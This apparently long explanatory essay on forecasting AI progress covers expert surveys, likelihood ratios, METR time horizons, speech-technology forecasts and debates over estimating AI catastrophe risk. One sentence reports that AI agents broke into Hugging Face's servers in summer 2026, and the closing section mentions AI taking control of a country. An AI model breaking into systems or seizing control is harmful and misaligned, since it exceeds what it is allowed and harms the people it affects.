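The 35% who chose "unsure" in Højer and colleagues' survey may also help to explain the 2022 guesses. Michael and colleagues let people skip a prediction but encouraged them to give their best guess, and the form had no "unsure" option. If a similar share of the NLP researchers in 2022 had no real idea what their colleagues thought, many of them just chose the middle option.

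## What does the disagreement imply for forecasting AI progress?

The disagreement about understanding is little help in forecasting by itself, because people on both sides can expect the same performance from future models. It becomes useful when someone who denies that models understand language also names a task that the models should fail. Measured performance is better evidence, and so are forecasts from panels asked directly for dates and probabilities, although those forecasts have included large errors too.

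### Does a lack of understanding limit what models can do?

Bender and Koller expected their octopus to fail once the islander needed help with something the messages hadn't covered. If a model has only learned which words tend to follow which, it should do well on problems that resemble its training text and badly on others. The taxi models that Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested behaved roughly like this, giving good directions until the researchers forced them off the planned route.

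In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes and responds to a broader argument by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge of the world can only come from observation and experiment. A model trained on every chemistry paper could still lack the result of an experiment nobody has run.

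Pinker's point is a good reason to doubt that a system could work everything out by thinking, but a weaker reason to expect models to stop improving. People face the same limit, and chemists get around it by running experiments. A model that can run programs or order laboratory tests can do the same.

Alexander replies that performance keeps rising whatever anyone calls it. He says that, in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass people. He also accuses Pinker of having doubted further progress at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019.

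The first part is hard to dispute, since a chess program can beat a person who understands chess without understanding it in any rich sense itself. But the step from "rising" to "will pass people" needs more support than Alexander gives it there. High jumpers improved for decades, for example, but the human body limits how high they can jump. To judge whether a trend will continue, a forecaster needs some idea of what drives it and what could stop it, such as a missing ability.

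Some forecasters leave understanding out of their models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures forecasting group, describes a model for predicting when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The original version relied on measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. If a lack of understanding does hold systems back, these measurements should eventually level off, and the predicted date would move later without anyone defining "understanding".

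The drawback is that this forecast would change only after the slowdown had begun, whereas a sceptic with a correct theory of what models lack could have warned of it earlier.

### When the two answers predict different results

A **likelihood ratio** is the probability of an observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the rival view is true. Multiplying your initial odds by this ratio gives the odds you should have after the observation.

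Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a lack of understanding limits what text-trained models can do. She plans to test a model on a standard written exam and on repairing an unfamiliar machine from a description of its parts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Result | Probability if there is a limit | Probability if there isn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability of "no limit" |
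|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes the exam | 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Model repairs the machine | 15% | 60% | 4 | 80% |
| Model fails to repair it | 85% | 40% | 0.47 | 32% |

The exam is a waste of her time, since both views predicted a pass. The repair test is worth running because either result would change her mind.

Suppose the sceptic objects only to the word "understand". He thinks that a system without experience of the world never understands anything, but he also gives it a 60% chance of repairing the machine. The ratio is then 60/60, or 1, so no result can move the forecaster towards his view or away from it, and the view doesn't help her forecast even if it is correct.

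The 49% who rejected the text-only statement in 2022 probably included both kinds of sceptic, but the survey doesn't show how many of each. If half of them gave a successful repair a 15% chance and half gave it 60%, the group's average prediction would be 37.5%. A successful repair would then be only 1.6 times as likely under "no limit" as under the group's average prediction, and would raise the probability of "no limit" from 50% to 62%. If the comparison were only with the sceptics who expected failure, the probability would rise to 80%.

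Respondents who accepted the text-only statement were more likely to see recent work as a step toward AGI, with a correlation of 0.42. A researcher's view on understanding is therefore a weak clue to their view on progress, and forecasters would do better to ask about progress directly.

### What to do with a split field

If 51% of respondents agree with a claim, the average probability that all respondents assign to it could be far above or below 51%. For example, it would be far above 51% if everyone who agreed was certain and everyone else was nearly persuaded.

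Even when a survey asks for probabilities, the average can hide the split among researchers. If half of them gave a 90% chance that AI will be able to do any office job by 2040 and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50%, a forecast none of them made.

The 50% average is still useful, because someone who can't tell which camp is right should bet at about those odds. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, which averages 0.41 for someone who thinks both outcomes are equally likely. Choosing a camp at random therefore gives a worse expected score than using the average.

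Averaging the dates that researchers forecast can mislead planners. If one camp expects an AI milestone around 2035 and the other around 2085, the average is 2060, a year that both camps might consider unlikely. A training college that planned for 2060 would be 25 years late if the first camp was right and 25 years early if the second was.

The split also matters when news arrives. Suppose the optimists had given an 80% chance that AI would run a company's accounts unaided by 2030, and the pessimists had given 10%. If it happens, the optimists' view becomes eight times as credible as the pessimists', and the combined forecast for office jobs should be:

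(8/9) × 90% + (1/9) × 10% ≈ 81%

If it doesn't happen, the weights become 2 to 9 and the forecast drops to about 25%. For simplicity, this assumes that each camp's own forecast for 2040 stays the same. Someone who had written down only "50%" couldn't work out either revision.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median therefore leaves out a lot of disagreement, but it would also be wrong to picture the experts as confident in opposing views, and the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 didn't divide neatly into two camps either.

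### The 2022 statements that time can test

Unlike the text-only statement, a few others in the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues were predictions that events can support or contradict.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Agreed | Deadline | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most widely cited papers of the next ten years are more likely to come from industry than academia | 82% | 2032 | Open |
| An "NLP winter" will come within ten years, with funding and jobs in NLP research and development at least 50% below their peak | 30% | 2032 | Open, with no sign of one in AI as a whole |
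| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary to solve some important problems | 50% | None | Open, and hard to settle |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will clearly inspire one or more of the top five systems by citations in 2030 | 61% | 2030 | Open |

None of the deadlines has passed, and nobody appears to have published a running score.

Whether the prediction about industry comes true depends on what companies publish. If they keep their best methods secret, the most widely cited papers could come from universities even though the most important work happens in industry. Some respondents also commented that citations are a poor measure of value. A forecaster should decide beforehand how to count a paper with authors from both industry and universities.

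Although 62% of respondents expected an NLP "winter" within 30 years, only 7% agreed without reservation. The AI industry hasn't slowed down. In September 2026, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described executives as still racing to build superintelligence in their article *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. NLP could still have its own winter while AI booms. Michael and colleagues suggest that respondents might have expected innovation to stall, a few rich companies to take over the field, or the border between NLP and the rest of AI to disappear. Only a stall would mean that models improve more slowly. If the border disappeared, the number of jobs labelled "NLP" might halve because the same people had new job titles.

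Chatbots do a great deal without built-in grammar trees, which is some evidence against the statement about linguistic structure. Their success also fits the "Bitter Lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argues that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. But the statement is nearly impossible to refute, because it is true if even one important problem needs such structure, and a supporter can always point to a problem that remains unsolved. It is also difficult to prove, because if a system with grammar trees solved a problem first, another system might solve it later without them.

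The prediction for 2030 surprised Michael and colleagues. The statement required clear inspiration from a specific, non-trivial result from the last 50 years. They thought the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't meet this standard, since those systems took little more from cognitive science than rough ideas of neurons, attention and tokens, all more than 50 years old. If "most-cited in 2030" means total citations by then, older systems will have had more time to collect them, so many of the candidates probably exist already and somebody could draw up a provisional list now. People would still disagree about whether any inspiration was "clear".

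### A panel that asks for forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests) and a sample of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

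The survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

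The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would misreport it. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the probability by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so the date is around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different respondents. The latest dates from AI Impacts are 2042 or 2098, depending on the wording of the question.

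Panelists were also predicting what other panelists would agree on, which isn't quite the same as predicting what AI will do. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised that post and its first report after readers found an error involving a question that also asked for a prediction about other people's judgements.

The panel has an advantage over the polls of NLP researchers because it surveys the same people again, so newcomers can't explain changes in its results. Twice between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed little, though,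 with 74% staying within one point of their first.

### Where results caught up with the forecasts

The panel also predicted a measured quantity, the *time horizon* of AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates it by recording how long software tasks take human experts and finding the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours succeeds in about four out of five attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours.

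| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That beat the public's forecast for the whole year and came within 18 minutes of the experts' forecast, with more than seven months left in the year.

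The experts' two median forecasts also imply, oddly, that progress will suddenly become at least four times as slow. They expected the increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, which is log₂(3.4/1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings, to take a little over eight months, or seven months per doubling. They expected the increase from 3.4 to 8 hours, which is also log₂(8/3.4) ≈ 1.2 doublings, to take three to four years.

That could be justified if long tasks require planning or learning on the job that models lack, as many respondents to the AAAI survey believed of today's methods. But an expert who thinks so should expect the slowdown to appear soon in METR's results, and the first result after the survey opened showed no slowdown.

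The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR put the 50% horizon of the same Mythos preview at 16 hours or more, at least five times its 80% horizon. A company may care about the 50% horizon if it can check and repeat the work, but will care about the 80% horizon if it can't, and for some jobs even 80% is far too low. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. These are all software tasks, where it is often easy to test whether the work is right, so the results are little evidence of how well a model would manage a difficult negotiation.

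An older forecast did much worse. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

The experts gave the result a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The likelihood ratio is about 3.7, which is moderate evidence for trusting the experts on this kind of question. But one surprise isn't much to judge a group by, because the tournament had 172 questions, and if someone gives 2.3% to each of 172 events, about four should happen even if the forecasts are accurate. The contest also consists of problems that people have already solved, so a gold medal didn't show that AI could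 do original research.

In summer 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is a different kind of evidence, because it proves that systems can do something outside a test designed to measure it. But it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar attempts would fail. None of these results shows whether the systems understand anything, so a sceptic who objects only to the word "understand" can accept all of them.

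### Speech researchers have been guessing dates since 1997

The longest comparable record of researchers' forecasts comes from speech technology, a field related to NLP. Every six years, researchers at a workshop on speech recognition have estimated when certain statements would come true, with "never" as an option. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) combines the five surveys. The table covers the 12 statements that appeared in all of them.

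| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

Between 1997 and 2009, the median forecast date moved 18 years later, although only 12 years had passed. The researchers found the first results so gloomy that they agreed not to publish them, in case funding agencies saw them. After 2009, the forecast dates came closer, and almost no one answered "never".

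Forecasts for individual milestones moved in different directions. The n-gram models in the last row below predict the next word from the few words before it and were standard in speech recognition for decades.

| Milestone | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice recognition is common in homes | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| People normally book flights by talking to a machine on the phone | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
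| Speech recognition is as accurate as an average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A caller can chat to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Most systems have completely abandoned n-grams | – | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |

The researchers were far too optimistic about the first two milestones, which depend on what people buy and use. Researchers in 1997 predicted that booking a flight by voice was ten years away, and those in 2021 predicted nine years. The technology may have been too poor for a long time, but websites also gave travellers an easier way to book.

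In the last row, which is about methods, respondents erred in the other direction. In 2003, 47% said the field would never completely abandon n-grams. By 2021 nobody said this. The 41% who thought the field would never abandon hidden Markov models, which were the standard way to represent the sounds of speech, made a similar mistake. People who have spent years on a technique may find it hard to imagine the field without it. NLP researchers who called linguistic structure necessary in 2022 could be making the same mistake, and so could those who think today's language models will last.

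The pattern isn't perfect, since the predicted date for matching a human transcriber also slipped by ten years. But it is a good reason to forecast what systems can do separately from how widely people will use them. For example, someone can expect capable AI soon and still expect offices to change slowly.

The apparent jump in optimism in 2021 is based on only 21 people's answers, so each person accounts for almost 5 percentage points. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer, particularly since 62% of respondents gave their names, compared with 11% in 2015. In 2009, Moore found no link between how long people had worked in the field and how optimistic they were.

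### Can anyone forecast an AI catastrophe?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly.

Narayanan and Kapoor think probability estimates of AI existential risk should have no role in public policy. They first made the case in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They republished it there in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they say the latest estimates are no more rigorous.

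Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. An astronomer can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third way is personal judgement, and they say that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

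A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would give a one-in-a-million disaster a 1% chance, overestimating the risk by a factor of 10,000. But their scores would differ only on very rare events, and only slightly. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, you would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with the Brier score.

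This is a strong argument against treating 3% or 10% as a measurement. It also counts against polling researchers for this purpose, and Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should ignore aggregate numbers from such surveys. They don't object to all forecasting of AI progress, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They think milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects are much better subjects, because these happen often enough for forecasters to build a track record.

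In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions are all over the place because "we are clueless". When forecasts vary this widely, most of the forecasters must be badly wrong. Some could still be right, but the spread gives an outsider no way to tell which.

The main reply is that governments have to decide something anyway. A minister who does nothing about AI risk is acting as if the risk were small, which is also an estimate, though a vaguer one. A reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

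Some people are trying to get better estimates of AI risk. The post *How do we make uncertainty usable* suggests looking for figures that would be acceptable in ordinary risk management, instead of only defending subjective probabilities. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI causing losses of different sizes, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds up to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. Smaller disasters are more common, so forecasts of them can be checked and may be informative about larger ones. But an AI system that takes control of a country may have little in common with one that crashes a payment network.

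Decisions don't always need a precise probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but recommends ways to handle uncertainty without asking for a single number. One simple approach is to work out how likely a disaster would have to be for a precaution to be worth taking.

Suppose, again with invented costs, that a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £50 billion if the disaster came. It is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above 1/50, or 2%. The experts' estimate of 3% is above this threshold and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it, so the decision depends on which group is right. If the precaution would prevent a loss of £1,000 billion, the threshold is 0.1%, and the precaution is worth buying on either estimate.

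Narayanan and Kapoor would object that this reasoning doesn't work for extinction. If the loss is big enough, the threshold falls almost to zero, and even a baseless guess can justify any policy. They prefer measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk from AI were negligible, and they think governments spend far too little on protection against disasters such as pandemics and large cyberattacks. Many people who worry about superintelligence could support that spending too. They would still disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether to slow down AI development, which has large downsides if the risk is tiny but could be essential if it isn't.
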